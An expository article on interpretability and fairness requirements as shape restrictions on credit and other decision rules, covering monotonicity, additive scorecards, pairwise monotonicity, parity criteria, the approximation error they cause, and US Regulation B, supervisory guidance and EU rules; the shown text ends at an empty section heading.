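# Interpretability and fairness requirements as shape restrictions on decision rules, and what they cost in accuracy

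## Decision rules and the set of rules a requirement permits

Banks, universities, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a place, a treatment or a grant. The law, a regulator or their own standards often require these models to respond to a person's record in ways people can understand and accept. For example, paying a bill earlier must never lower a credit score. Such a requirement is a shape restriction. It can make a model fairer or easier to interpret, but it can also make the model less accurate, because the best predictor may violate the restriction.

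Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, used the records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan to train a model that predicted the risk of default from marital status and the number of months a person was behind on their bills in April 2005. The model predicted a lower risk for people five or six months behind than for people two or three months behind. A lender who used these predictions to set credit scores would reward some customers for leaving a bill unpaid for another three months. The reversal occurred because only 122 of the roughly 21,000 training records belonged to people three or more months behind, so default rates in this group were noisy and the model fitted the noise. When Wang and Gupta retrained the model with the restriction that predicted risk may never fall as the delay grows, the reversal disappeared.

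This also happens outside credit data. The same researchers trained a neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. At one low test score, the network rated a student with a grade average of 2.7 above a student with a 3.5.

Sparse data can explain these reversals, but more data would not always remove them. Lenders may close the worst accounts before the fifth month, for example, so that the people who remain really are better risks. A lender bound by the requirement must then ignore a real difference in risk. We need a few definitions to measure the resulting loss of accuracy.

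### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A decision rule is a function that turns a person's recorded features, written x, into a decision such as accept or refuse. Most rules use a model to compute a score f(x) and accept everyone whose score reaches a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the FICO score, the common American credit score, as its example. A lender that raises the threshold refuses more people who would default, but also more who would repay.

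The notation here follows Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, which the three economists revised in October 2026. Subtract the threshold from the score, so that the cut-off sits at zero. The prediction set of the rule is then

G = {x : f(x) ≥ 0},

the set of feature values for which the decision is to accept. Two models with quite different scores can have the same prediction set, and as far as yes and no are concerned they are the same rule.

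Let Y = +1 if the person turns out well, for instance by repaying, and Y = −1 otherwise. The classification risk R is the probability that the decision and the outcome disagree:

R(f) = P(sign f(X) ≠ Y),

where a score of exactly zero counts as positive. The other quantity that matters is the probability of a good outcome given the features,

η(x) = P(Y = +1 | X = x).

If a lender accepts everyone with features x, it is wrong about a share 1 − η(x) of them, and if it refuses them all, it is wrong about a share η(x). It therefore makes the fewest mistakes by accepting applicants exactly when η(x) is at least one half. This is the first-best rule, or Bayes rule, and no other function of the same features has a lower risk. Its risk is usually well above zero because people with the same features have different outcomes.

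The risk of any rule depends on its prediction set alone, and Kitagawa and colleagues write it in a form that is easy to read:

R(G) = P(Y = +1) + ∫ over G of (1 − 2η(x)) dP(x).

If a rule refuses everybody, its mistakes are exactly the good payers, and their share of the population is the first term. Adding a type of applicant x to G then changes the risk by 1 − 2η(x) times that type's share of the population, so it lowers the risk if η(x) is above one half and raises it if η(x) is below.

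Few lenders regard the two mistakes as equally bad. If a default costs five times as much as a lost good customer, the sensible cut-off for η moves from 1/2 to 5/6. Kitagawa and colleagues show that a problem with weighted mistakes is equivalent to an unweighted one in a reweighted population, so the definitions still apply. They also apply to public programmes that must decide whom to assign to, say, job training. The data then come from an experiment, or from a study that can stand in for one, and the weights are chosen so that minimising the weighted mistakes gives the best average outcome.

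### From a requirement to a permitted class

A requirement divides prediction sets into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Collect the acceptable sets in a family, 𝒢. The permitted class then contains every rule whose prediction set belongs to that family:

F(𝒢) = {f : G ∈ 𝒢, where G is the prediction set of f}.

The learning algorithm must choose from this class, whatever the data look like. The second-best rule is the one in the class with the lowest classification risk.

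An invented example shows the difference between first-best and second-best. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants are up to date with their bills and repay with probability 0.85. Another 15 per cent are two months behind and repay with probability 0.40. The last 5 per cent are five months behind but repay with probability 0.55. The requirement is that no applicant gets a worse decision for being fewer months behind.

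| Months behind at which the lender accepts | Permitted? | Classification risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | No | 20.25% |
| 0 only | Yes | 20.75% |
| 0, 2 and 5 | Yes | 23.25% |
| 0 and 2 | Yes | 23.75% |
| None | Yes | 76.75% |

The first-best rule accepts people at zero and at five months, which the requirement forbids. The second-best rule accepts only people who are up to date, so it refuses the five-month group even though more than half of them would have repaid. The difference between the two rules' risks, here half a percentage point, is the approximation error. More data does not remove it, because it comes from the class of permitted rules. A lender who learns the rule from a finite sample also faces estimation error, which is the gap in risk between the rule it learns and the second-best rule. This error shrinks with more data if the training method is sound.

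The source of 𝒢 makes this setting unusual in statistics. Statisticians have imposed monotone shapes for decades, mostly because they believed the true relationship was monotone and wanted to protect their estimates from noise. If that belief is right, the class contains a first-best rule and the approximation error is zero. A norm offers no such assurance. "Do not punish people for paying early" is a judgement about how to treat people, and it would stand even if early payers defaulted more. Kitagawa and colleagues call a class misspecified when its lowest achievable risk exceeds that of the first-best rule, and they argue that there is little reason to assume a class based on a norm is correctly specified. Such a restriction may therefore reduce accuracy, even if its formula is identical to one based on a belief about the true relationship. The size of the loss depends on the population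 and has to be worked out or measured.

In exchange for the lost accuracy, the developer gets a guarantee that holds for whichever rule the algorithm chooses, because every rule in the class satisfies the restriction. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) illustrates this with the law school example. Before training begins, the developer can promise students that better grades and test scores will never count against them.

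### Monotone rules

Monotonicity is the restriction in the Taiwanese example. Raising a chosen input, all else equal, must never move the output in the forbidden direction. If z is the input in question and x stands for the rest of the record, Wang and Gupta write the condition as

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

This requirement is called individual monotonicity. American credit law has a related rule that forbids scoring systems from counting an elderly applicant's age against them.

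With several such inputs, the compact way to state the condition uses a partial order. Write x ⪯ x′ when x′ is at least as good as x on every input that the requirement covers and equal to it on all others. A prediction set G is monotone if

x ∈ G and x ⪯ x′ together imply x′ ∈ G.

Under this restriction, a lender who accepts an applicant with two late payments must also accept an otherwise identical applicant with one. The order is only partial because many pairs of applicants can't be compared. If one applicant has a higher income and the other has fewer late payments, the restriction doesn't determine who should do better. It therefore leaves far more freedom than a linear formula does.

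Practitioners also make exceptions. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, build two realistic credit scorecards from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. They make nearly every input monotone, which is established good practice in the industry but not a legal requirement. One exception is the number of open loans, where more loans must mean more risk except at zero, because an applicant with no loans may have little repayment history and can be a worse risk than an applicant with one.

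### Linear rules, small trees and additive models

Interpretability requirements usually fix the form of the rule and leave its direction open. The oldest form is the linear rule, whose prediction set is a half-space:

G = {x : β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ ≥ 0},

with a constant among the inputs to take care of the threshold. An example is a rule that adds two points for every thousand euros of income, deducts five for every late payment and accepts at ten. A small decision tree is another simple form. It consists of a few yes-or-no questions, and its prediction set is a union of boxes: accept, say, anyone who has never been 90 days late and who uses less than half of their card limit. The requirement here is a cap on the number of questions.

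Real scorecards are a little more flexible than the linear formula. The developer divides each input into bins and assigns points to each bin, so the score is still linear in the bins but is a sum of step functions of the original inputs. On the semi-automated card that Poretschkin and Naeven built, an applicant receives 8 points for no payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years, −13 for one and −28 for two or more. Every 20 additional points double the odds of repayment, so the first such late payment, which lowers the score by 21 points, roughly halves them.

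That makes it a special case of the additive model, whose score is a sum of one curve per input:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

Anyone can draw an additive model's curves and read off what each input contributes, but the model leaves out interactions between inputs. If two inputs can each be low or high, the scores of low-low and high-high add up to the same total as the scores of low-high and high-low in any additive model. No additive rule can therefore accept the first two combinations and refuse the other two, even if the good payers in the data are exactly the people with the first two.

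A readable model can still be unreasonable. The Taiwanese model that favoured people five months behind was additive, with a curve of only 20 adjustable points for each input. A plot of the curve would have revealed the problem at once, but ruling it out took a monotonicity requirement.

### Pairwise monotonicity

Requiring a score to be monotonic in each input separately does not restrict how the inputs' effects compare. Credit files typically keep separate counts of payments that were 30 to 59 days late, 60 to 89 days late, and 90 or more days late. A score can fall as each count rises and still fall more for a 30-day delay than for a 90-day one. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) states the missing condition that, for the same number of late payments, longer delays must lower the score more.

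Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish a strong and a weak form. Let f now be the predicted probability of default, so that larger is worse, let a be the count of serious delinquencies and b the count of mild ones. Strong pairwise monotonicity means that

f(a, b + c) ≤ f(a + c, b) for all a, b and all c > 0,

with everything else on the record unchanged. In words, c further serious delinquencies must always raise the predicted risk at least as much as c further mild ones. The weak form demands this only where a = b, that is, where the person starts with equally many of each. Chen and Ye consider the strong form right for differences in severity, such as a felony against a misdemeanour, and the weak form right for differences in time, such as a recent late payment against an old one.

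The scorecard quoted above looks sensible but fails even the weak form of the condition. It is monotone in each delinquency count taken separately. For payments 90 days late or more, it gives 6 points for none and −36 for one or more. An applicant who already has one 90-day delinquency and one 30-day delinquency therefore loses no further points for a second 90-day delinquency, but loses 15 points for a second 30-day delinquency. The developers required every bin to hold at least 5 per cent of borrowers, and probably too few people have a second 90-day delinquency to fill a separate bin.

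This problem cannot always be fixed within an additive model. In an example from Chen and Ye, one serious delinquency gives a default probability of 0.3, two give 0.4, and one mild delinquency gives 0.2. The true probability for a person with one of each is 0.35, but the training data contain no such person. An additive model that fits all the other cases perfectly must give this person 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is worse than two serious delinquencies. Someone in that position could improve their score by leaving the milder debt unpaid for another month. Chen and Ye prove more generally that, in an additive model with smooth curves, if the curve for the serious count is flat at any point, strong pairwise monotonicity forces the curve for the mild count to be flat everywhere. Flat stretches are common because the tenth delinquency usually adds much less risk than the first, and where they occur,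 no useful model can be both additive and strongly pairwise monotonic.

### Similar treatment and equal rates

All the conditions so far have a direction, a better and a worse. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a principle that has none: treat similar people similarly. They assume a metric d(x, y) that measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different two people are for the purpose at hand. The rule M may be random, so that it assigns to each person a probability of acceptance, and it must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, meaning a cap on how fast the output may change:

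D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

where D is the distance between the two probability distributions over decisions. For a simple accept-or-refuse decision, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of acceptance.

Randomness is essential because a deterministic rule gives D = 1 for any two people on opposite sides of its boundary, which violates the condition unless the metric puts them at the maximum distance. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) applies the condition, with a small tolerance, to a score between −1 and 1, which needs no randomness unless someone converts the score into a yes-or-no decision. Obtaining the metric is a harder problem. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it publicly, and they concede that its availability is among the hardest parts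 of their framework to justify.

Statistical parity is the requirement that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. With A marking membership in a protected group, it reads

P(X ∈ G | A = 1) = P(X ∈ G | A = 0).

Under demographic parity, a lender that accepts 30 per cent of men must accept 30 per cent of women. Dwork and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues both find this inadequate on its own. A lender could accept the best 30 per cent of one group, choose 30 per cent of the other carelessly, and still satisfy parity. If the groups repay at different rates, parity also forbids a perfect predictor, which would accept exactly the people who will repay.

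Hardt and colleagues therefore propose equal opportunity, which compares only people whose true outcome is good:

P(X ∈ G | Y = +1, A = 1) = P(X ∈ G | Y = +1, A = 0).

The share who get the loan must be the same for women who would repay as for men who would repay. A perfect predictor always satisfies this. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires the share to be the same for women and men who would not repay.

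### Individuals and averages

Parity and equal opportunity also fit into the framework of Kitagawa and colleagues as families of permitted prediction sets, but whether a given G belongs to the family depends on who the applicants are. Suppose a lender accepts everyone who earns above 2,000 euros a month, and in one town half of each group earns more than that. The rule satisfies parity there. The same rule may violate parity in the next town, or in the same town after a factory closes. Whether the rule is monotone in income depends only on the rule, so it is monotone in both towns.

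Monotonicity protects each applicant in a comparison with an otherwise identical applicant, which parity does not do because it constrains only group averages. Wang and Gupta give the example of a national agency that must fund poorer schools at least as often as richer ones on average. The agency can meet that target and still favour richer schools in some states. If the state is the only other input, a monotone rule prevents this in every state.

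Auditors also need different evidence to check the two kinds of requirement. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious when it depends only on the joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and group membership. An auditor can check such a criterion from a table of past cases without seeing the formula. To check monotonicity, the auditor needs the formula, or at least a way to run it on invented applicants and change one entry at a time, but doesn't need outcomes or any knowledge of the population.

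### The boundary and the whole score

A requirement can apply to the yes-or-no boundary alone or to the score everywhere. In the example with three kinds of applicant, let the scores be 0.6 for people who are up to date, −0.5 for people two months behind and −0.2 for people five months behind. With the threshold at zero, the lender accepts only the first group, so the prediction set is monotone as required. But the score is not monotone, because it ranks the five-month group above the two-month group. If the lender lowers the threshold to −0.3, or uses the score to set interest rates, it again favors people five months behind over people two months behind, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

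To exclude this, the requirement has to hold at every possible threshold. In the terms of Kitagawa and colleagues, each level set

{x : f(x) ≥ t}

must belong to 𝒢, whatever the value of t. For monotone sets this amounts to saying that the score itself is monotone. The same distinction runs through the other families. A linear boundary does not imply a linear score, because a wildly curved function may happen to cross zero along a straight line. An additive model, by contrast, restricts the score everywhere. Parity at one threshold says little about parity at another, whereas a score that is independent of group membership given the true outcome meets equalized odds at all of them.

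The difference matters in practice even to a lender who only says yes or no at one fixed threshold, because of how rules are trained. Minimising the number of mistakes directly is hard, so most algorithms instead minimise a surrogate loss, a penalty that is easier to minimise and depends on the size of the score as well as its sign. Under a restriction, the rule that minimises the surrogate loss can differ from the rule that makes the fewest mistakes.

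## Why laws, supervisors and ethical principles ask for restricted shapes

American credit law explicitly restricts the shape of a scoring rule in one input, the applicant's age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. The amended text, in GovInfo's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, still lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but forbids them to assign a negative factor or value to an elderly applicant's age. A White House file on the bill, now in the Ford Library (1976), describes the aim as keeping lenders from using age in a "biased, unscientific, and arbitrary manner".

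### The age rule as an inequality

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, turns the Act into detailed rules in its Regulation B. The age rule is in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. According to the official commentary, a lender that awards points by age band must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points as the most favoured band of younger applicants. If s(b) is the number of points for band b, the rule is

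s(e) ≥ s(b) for every band e aged 62 or over and every band b under 62.

This rule is weaker than monotonicity in age. It applies only to pairs of otherwise identical applicants in which one is under 62 and the other is 62 or older. Below 62, the points may rise and fall with age in any pattern. A score that never falls with age satisfies the rule, but so do many scores that fall at some ages.

The invented scorecard below breaks the rule because, based on the data, the oldest band would get 25 points, ten fewer than people in their forties.

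| Age band | Points suggested by the data | Lawful repair | Repair that is also monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 25–39 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40–49 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 50–61 | 28 | 28 | 35 |
| 62 and over | 25 | 35 | 35 |

Raising the oldest band to 35 points makes the card lawful, even though people in their fifties still score below people in their forties. The lender could also cap every younger band at 25, or stop scoring age. If the original points were right, each of these changes makes the card less accurate. On a card where 20 points double the odds of repayment, a lender that adds ten points treats elderly applicants as if their odds were about 1.4 times the odds estimated from the data.

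The definitions in the Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B, in eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, add a second condition. A value for elderly applicants is negative if it is lower than either the value for the most favoured younger class or the value the lender's experience warrants. If the data suggested 45 points for the oldest band, a lender that awarded 35 would satisfy the inequality but still break the rule. Lenders must therefore give elderly applicants any advantage the data support, and must not score them below the most favoured younger class even if the data support a lower score.

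This permission applies only to statistically sound scoring systems. Such a system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and the lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. If the system fails validation, it no longer qualifies, and the lender may then consider age only to assess something else about the applicant, such as whether someone close to retirement will have enough income to repay the loan.

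The commentary describes the rule in terms of points, which suits an additive scorecard. In a model with interactions, the effect of age varies from one applicant to the next. The commentary also requires lenders to treat applicants of 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones, and the natural translation is

f(x, a) ≤ f(x, a′) for every record x whenever a < 62 ≤ a′,

where f is a score that is higher for better applicants. The CFPB doesn't spell this out, so it is an interpretation.

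### Separate scorecards for separate ages

Some lenders use different scorecards for different age groups, such as one for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else. Under the commentary, such a system does not count as scoring age, because the second card covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly.

This leaves a gap in the protection. Suppose the card for young applicants gives 15 points for two years at the same address, the general card gives 5, and the cards are otherwise identical. A 24-year-old with two years at the same address then scores 10 points more than a 66-year-old with the same record. The inequality above fails, but the lender has not broken the age rule.

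If the lender adds a third card for applicants aged 62 or over, however, the system does score age, and the lender must make sure that it assigns no negative value to the age of elderly applicants "as a class". This standard is looser than a guarantee for every record, since one card may deduct more points for late payments but award more for length of residence. The commentary gives no formula for comparing the cards.

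### Inputs that must have no effect

Regulation B generally goes further for race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, and forbids lenders to consider these characteristics at all. The score must therefore be flat in each of these inputs.

The rules on income resemble the pairwise conditions on mild and serious delinquencies. A lender may not discount income because it comes from part-time work or a pension. It may consider how likely the income is to continue, but only from the applicant's own circumstances, not from group statistics. Unless those circumstances justify a discount, a thousand dollars of pension must therefore count as much as a thousand dollars of wages.

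Lenders also may not use aggregate statistics about how likely any category of people is to have children and lose income as a result, even if the statistics are accurate. So Congress and the regulators have already accepted, for several inputs, that a lender must sometimes ignore a pattern that would help it predict repayment.

### Reasons for refusal

Other legal duties favour restricted shapes without explicitly requiring them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

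The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* explains how a lender can find these reasons in a scoring system. In one accepted method, the lender averages the points on each factor for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. Suppose a refused applicant has −13 points for late payments, where those who just passed averaged 2, and 4 points for length of residence, where they averaged 12. The shortfalls are 15 and 8, so late payments come first and length of residence second. A second method uses the averages of all applicants.

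Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as it does in an additive model. In a model with interactions, the contribution of late payments depends on the rest of the record, so the lender must first choose how to divide the score among the factors. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar, so lenders may use models with interactions, but an additive score makes the duty much easier to meet.

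The link to monotonicity is weaker. The CFPB doesn't mention monotonicity, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The notice must also give the true reason even when its connection with creditworthiness is obscure, as with the age of the applicant's car. A lender can therefore comply while using a score that rises and falls erratically as a factor increases. Practitioners who derive a need for monotonicity from the duty to give reasons are inferring that monotone models would give applicants more helpful ones, which is a claim about interpretability rather than a legal requirement.

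The CFPB has also withdrawn its strongest statement on complex models. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that they could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and remains in force, including for lenders with opaque models.

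### Supervisors and conceptual soundness

Bank supervisors care whether a model is reliable, which is a separate concern from how it treats applicants. The Federal Reserve issued the current American guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces SR 11-7, from 2011, and covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative or agentic AI.

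The agencies say that a bank validating a model should assess its conceptual soundness. The bank examines and documents the model's construction, the tests done during development, and the model's design, including its assumptions, data and developers' judgements. A review of the underlying theory may be important for some models, but for others the agencies consider it more practical to use "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. They also regard complexity as a source of risk, but they do not ask for monotone, additive or otherwise restricted models.

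The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Practitioners again infer the connection with monotonicity. Chen and Ye, for instance, present their work on pairwise monotonicity as a contribution to model risk management. The inference is reasonable, because a validator who sees predicted risk fall between the third and the fifth month of delay will ask for an explanation, and a developer who has none will probably have to change the model. A monotonicity restriction prevents such a fall.

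But the same guidance can count against a restriction. A developer who imposes monotonicity needs to justify that assumption. The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares predictions with what later happened. If people five months behind repay more often than people two months behind, a monotone model will misjudge at least one group year after year. The agencies treat such persistent deviations as a possible reason to adjust or rebuild the model. A bank that imposes the restriction as a norm should therefore record that it did so deliberately, or a later validator may remove it as an error.

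### European rules

In the European Union, the pressure comes mainly from duties to explain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might suffice to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

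A monotone rule suits this kind of explanation because the lender knows in advance in which direction each covered input can change the result. With a rule that reverses direction, a delay two months shorter might have hurt the applicant, and one five months shorter might have helped. The court did not require monotone rules, though, and a lender could meet its standard with a model of another shape.

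The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Among other duties, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The Act doesn't prescribe monotone scores either. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Act as a whole is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026).

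### The end of the effects test

The American rules discussed so far concern how a lender treats an individual record. For almost fifty years, Regulation B also contained a requirement about groups. Under its "effects test", a form of disparate-impact liability, a practice that was neutral on its face could be unlawful because it disproportionately hurt a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

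The CFPB removed the effects test in a final rule of 22 April 2026. The current § 1002.6(a) states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and adds that the CFPB had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. The new text still prohibits one form of indirect discrimination, in which a lender designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

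The effects test allowed lenders to depart from statistical parity if they could justify the rule that produced the difference. A lender could, for example, accept 50 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another. The test gave lenders a reason to measure the difference and to look for an alternative rule that predicted about as well with a smaller gap. Monotone rules were not exempt, since a rule can treat every pair of comparable applicants properly and still refuse one group far more often.

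Without the test, lenders have much less reason under Regulation B to examine group rates, but the requirements on individual records remain. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule did not change the duty to give reasons. The age rule also remains in the current text. The federal regulation has thus moved towards individual-level requirements, but only because the group-based one was removed.

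Group-based requirements persist elsewhere. NCLC notes that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and about other loans under some states' laws. Lee (2026) reported in September, in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, that the Mortgage Bankers Association had sued to stop New Jersey's rules, which took effect in late 2025. A national lender may therefore have to check group rates for only some products and places.

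The federal change may not last. The CFPB argues that the effects test conflicted with the wording of the Act. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, the same words the Supreme Court read as covering disparate impact in employment law, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting to the test. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on 29 October 2026, according to an NCLC press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in that suit.

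### Merit and need

Almost none of these laws require monotonicity outright, so a lender or agency that adopts it needs its own reasons. Wang and Gupta offer two ethical principles.

The first reason to restrict a rule's shape is that a decision-maker should not penalise good attributes. In one imagined example, a model uses a candidate's years of experience to predict how highly recruiters will rate their CV. If the recruiters in the training data discriminated against older candidates, the model will learn to mark down long experience. A monotonicity restriction prevents this by not letting the predicted rating fall as experience rises. The restricted model predicts the recruiters' ratings less accurately because it no longer copies their prejudice.

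The second principle is to favour the less fortunate when there is no other relevant difference. American transplant policy gives sicker patients higher scores, and an emergency room may treat the patient who has waited longest when patients are otherwise alike. Similar norms apply to punishment. Many people would object to a system that imposed a smaller fine for a longer parking violation, or punished a juvenile more severely than an adult for the same offence.

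These principles can conflict over a single input. A lender that regards income as a merit must never lower an applicant's score because income rises, while a scholarship fund that favours poorer students must never raise a score for that reason. Anyone who applied both principles to income would have to ignore it, since only a flat curve neither rises nor falls. Someone must therefore choose the principle for each use rather than infer it from data.

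The law also affects how American lenders can favour the less fortunate. They may openly favour applicants aged 62 or over. But if a lender favours applicants from poor neighbourhoods to advantage a racial group, the neighbourhood could count as an intentional proxy under the 2026 commentary, which covers advantage as well as disadvantage.

Wang and Gupta call their approach deontological, meaning it sets rules for treating each person, whatever the overall results. Most research on fair machine learning is consequentialist and compares results for whole groups. Monotonicity allows two similar applicants to be treated very differently as long as the difference goes in the right direction, whereas the principle of treating similar people similarly does not.

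### Resentment and incentives

Guy Cole and Sinead Williamson arrived at monotonicity independently in 2019, and according to Wang and Gupta, they wanted to reduce unfair resentment. A refused applicant has a strong complaint if the lender accepted someone whose record was the same except for an extra late payment. A monotone rule prevents this. However, the argument applies only to pairs of applicants that the restriction can compare, so it doesn't cover an applicant who loses to someone with fewer late payments but a lower income.

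A more practical argument concerns how people behave once they know the rule. If the score improves between the second and the fifth month of delay, a borrower who is two months behind can improve their score by not paying. This also harms the lender, because the pattern in its data came from borrowers who had no such reason to wait.

In the invented population from the previous section, the first-best rule accepted the 5 per cent of applicants who were five months behind, and its risk was 20.25 per cent, against 20.75 per cent for the best monotone rule. Now suppose that a third of the two-month group, or 5 per cent of all applicants, waits until the fifth month to get accepted, and that waiting doesn't change their repayment probability of 0.40. The five-month group doubles in size, and its average repayment probability falls from 0.55 to 0.475. The risk of the first-best rule rises to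 21.25 per cent, which is worse than the monotone rule. In general, if g per cent of all applicants switch groups, the risk is 20.25 + 0.2g per cent, so the first-best rule loses its advantage once g reaches 2.5, or one in six of the two-month group.

This example assumes that borrowers know the rule and can wait three months, which many can't. It also concerns an input that people control, whereas nobody can change their age, so the argument doesn't support the age rule.

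Even for inputs that people control, monotonicity doesn't guarantee good incentives. It only covers changes to one input while the others stay fixed, and real actions often change several inputs together. A borrower who uses savings to pay off a debt lowers both, and the score can fall even under a monotone model. Exceptions to monotonicity can also create bad incentives. On Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards, having no open loans can count as worse than having one, so a borrower may lose points by repaying the last loan. A monotone score may also be flat. On their semi-automated card, further serious delays after the first payment 90 days late don't change the score, so it doesn't discourage them.

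### When the norm is wrong about risk

A critic can object that a norm may rest on a mistaken view of risk, so that a lender who follows it refuses applicants who would repay or accepts ones who would default. This can also hurt the applicants who are accepted, since someone who gets a loan because of a generous restriction and then defaults may end up worse off than someone who was refused.

Wang and Gupta give an example in which clean data contradict a norm. Suppose a large university gives every student a grade average of 2.7. Its strong students look the same on paper as weak students from elsewhere, and a model may correctly learn that people with a 2.7 do better than people with slightly higher grades. A monotone model cannot represent this pattern, so it will underrate the university's graduates.

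In this case the lender or law school can often fix the data by adding the missing input. If the model also receives the name of the university, the restriction applies only to comparisons between students from the same university, and the conflict disappears. Many apparent conflicts between a norm and the data may arise this way, because monotonicity applies with all other inputs held fixed, and a missing input can't be held fixed. But the missing information may be unavailable or, like an applicant's race, unlawful to use.

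When a norm still conflicts with the data, whether to keep it depends on why the decision-maker adopted it. Evidence can refute a belief about risk, such as that more open loans always mean more risk, but not a judgement about how to treat people. The ban on using statistics about childbearing would lose its purpose if lenders could ignore it whenever the statistics were accurate. Before imposing a restriction, a lender can ask whether it would keep the restriction if the data contradicted it. If so, the lender needs to know how much accuracy it is giving up.

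## How a restriction changes the best achievable accuracy

The excess risk of a learned rule over the first-best rule is the approximation error plus the estimation error. Write f̂ for the learned rule, f* for the second-best rule and f_B for the first-best rule. Then, in the same order,

R(f̂) − R(f_B) = [R(f*) − R(f_B)] + [R(f̂) − R(f*)].

Tightening a requirement removes rules from the permitted class, so it can raise the approximation error but never lower it. It usually lowers the estimation error, because the learner has fewer rules to tell apart. The total error can therefore rise or fall.

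### The price of each changed decision

The approximation error has a simple formula. Let G_B be the first-best set, which contains every x with η(x) of at least one half, and let G be any other prediction set. The risk of a set is P(Y = +1) plus the integral of 1 − 2η over the set, so wherever G and G_B agree, the terms cancel when we subtract one risk from the other. Two kinds of people remain. Where G accepts and G_B refuses, η is below one half and each person adds 1 − 2η to the risk. Where G refuses and G_B accepts, each person adds 2η − 1. Both amounts equal |1 − 2η|, so

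R(G) − R(G_B) = ∫ over the points where G and G_B disagree of |1 − 2η(x)| dP(x).

For example, if 100 applicants each repay with probability 0.8, a lender that accepts them all makes 20 mistakes on average, and one that refuses them all makes 80. The difference is 60, or 100 × |1 − 2 × 0.8|. The formula holds for any population and any permitted class, provided both kinds of mistake count equally.

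A restriction does not lower the best achievable accuracy if it permits the first-best set. It lowers it only slightly when the second-best and first-best sets disagree about few people, or about people whose outcomes are close to a coin toss. In the earlier example, refusing the five-month group lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point because the group was small and its members' outcomes were uncertain. If they had repaid with probability 0.9, refusing them would have lowered accuracy by four points.

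A restriction lowers accuracy only where it changes the decision. If a lender would refuse people two months behind on payments and people five months behind either way, correcting the order of their scores doesn't make its yes-or-no decisions less accurate.

### An example with three values

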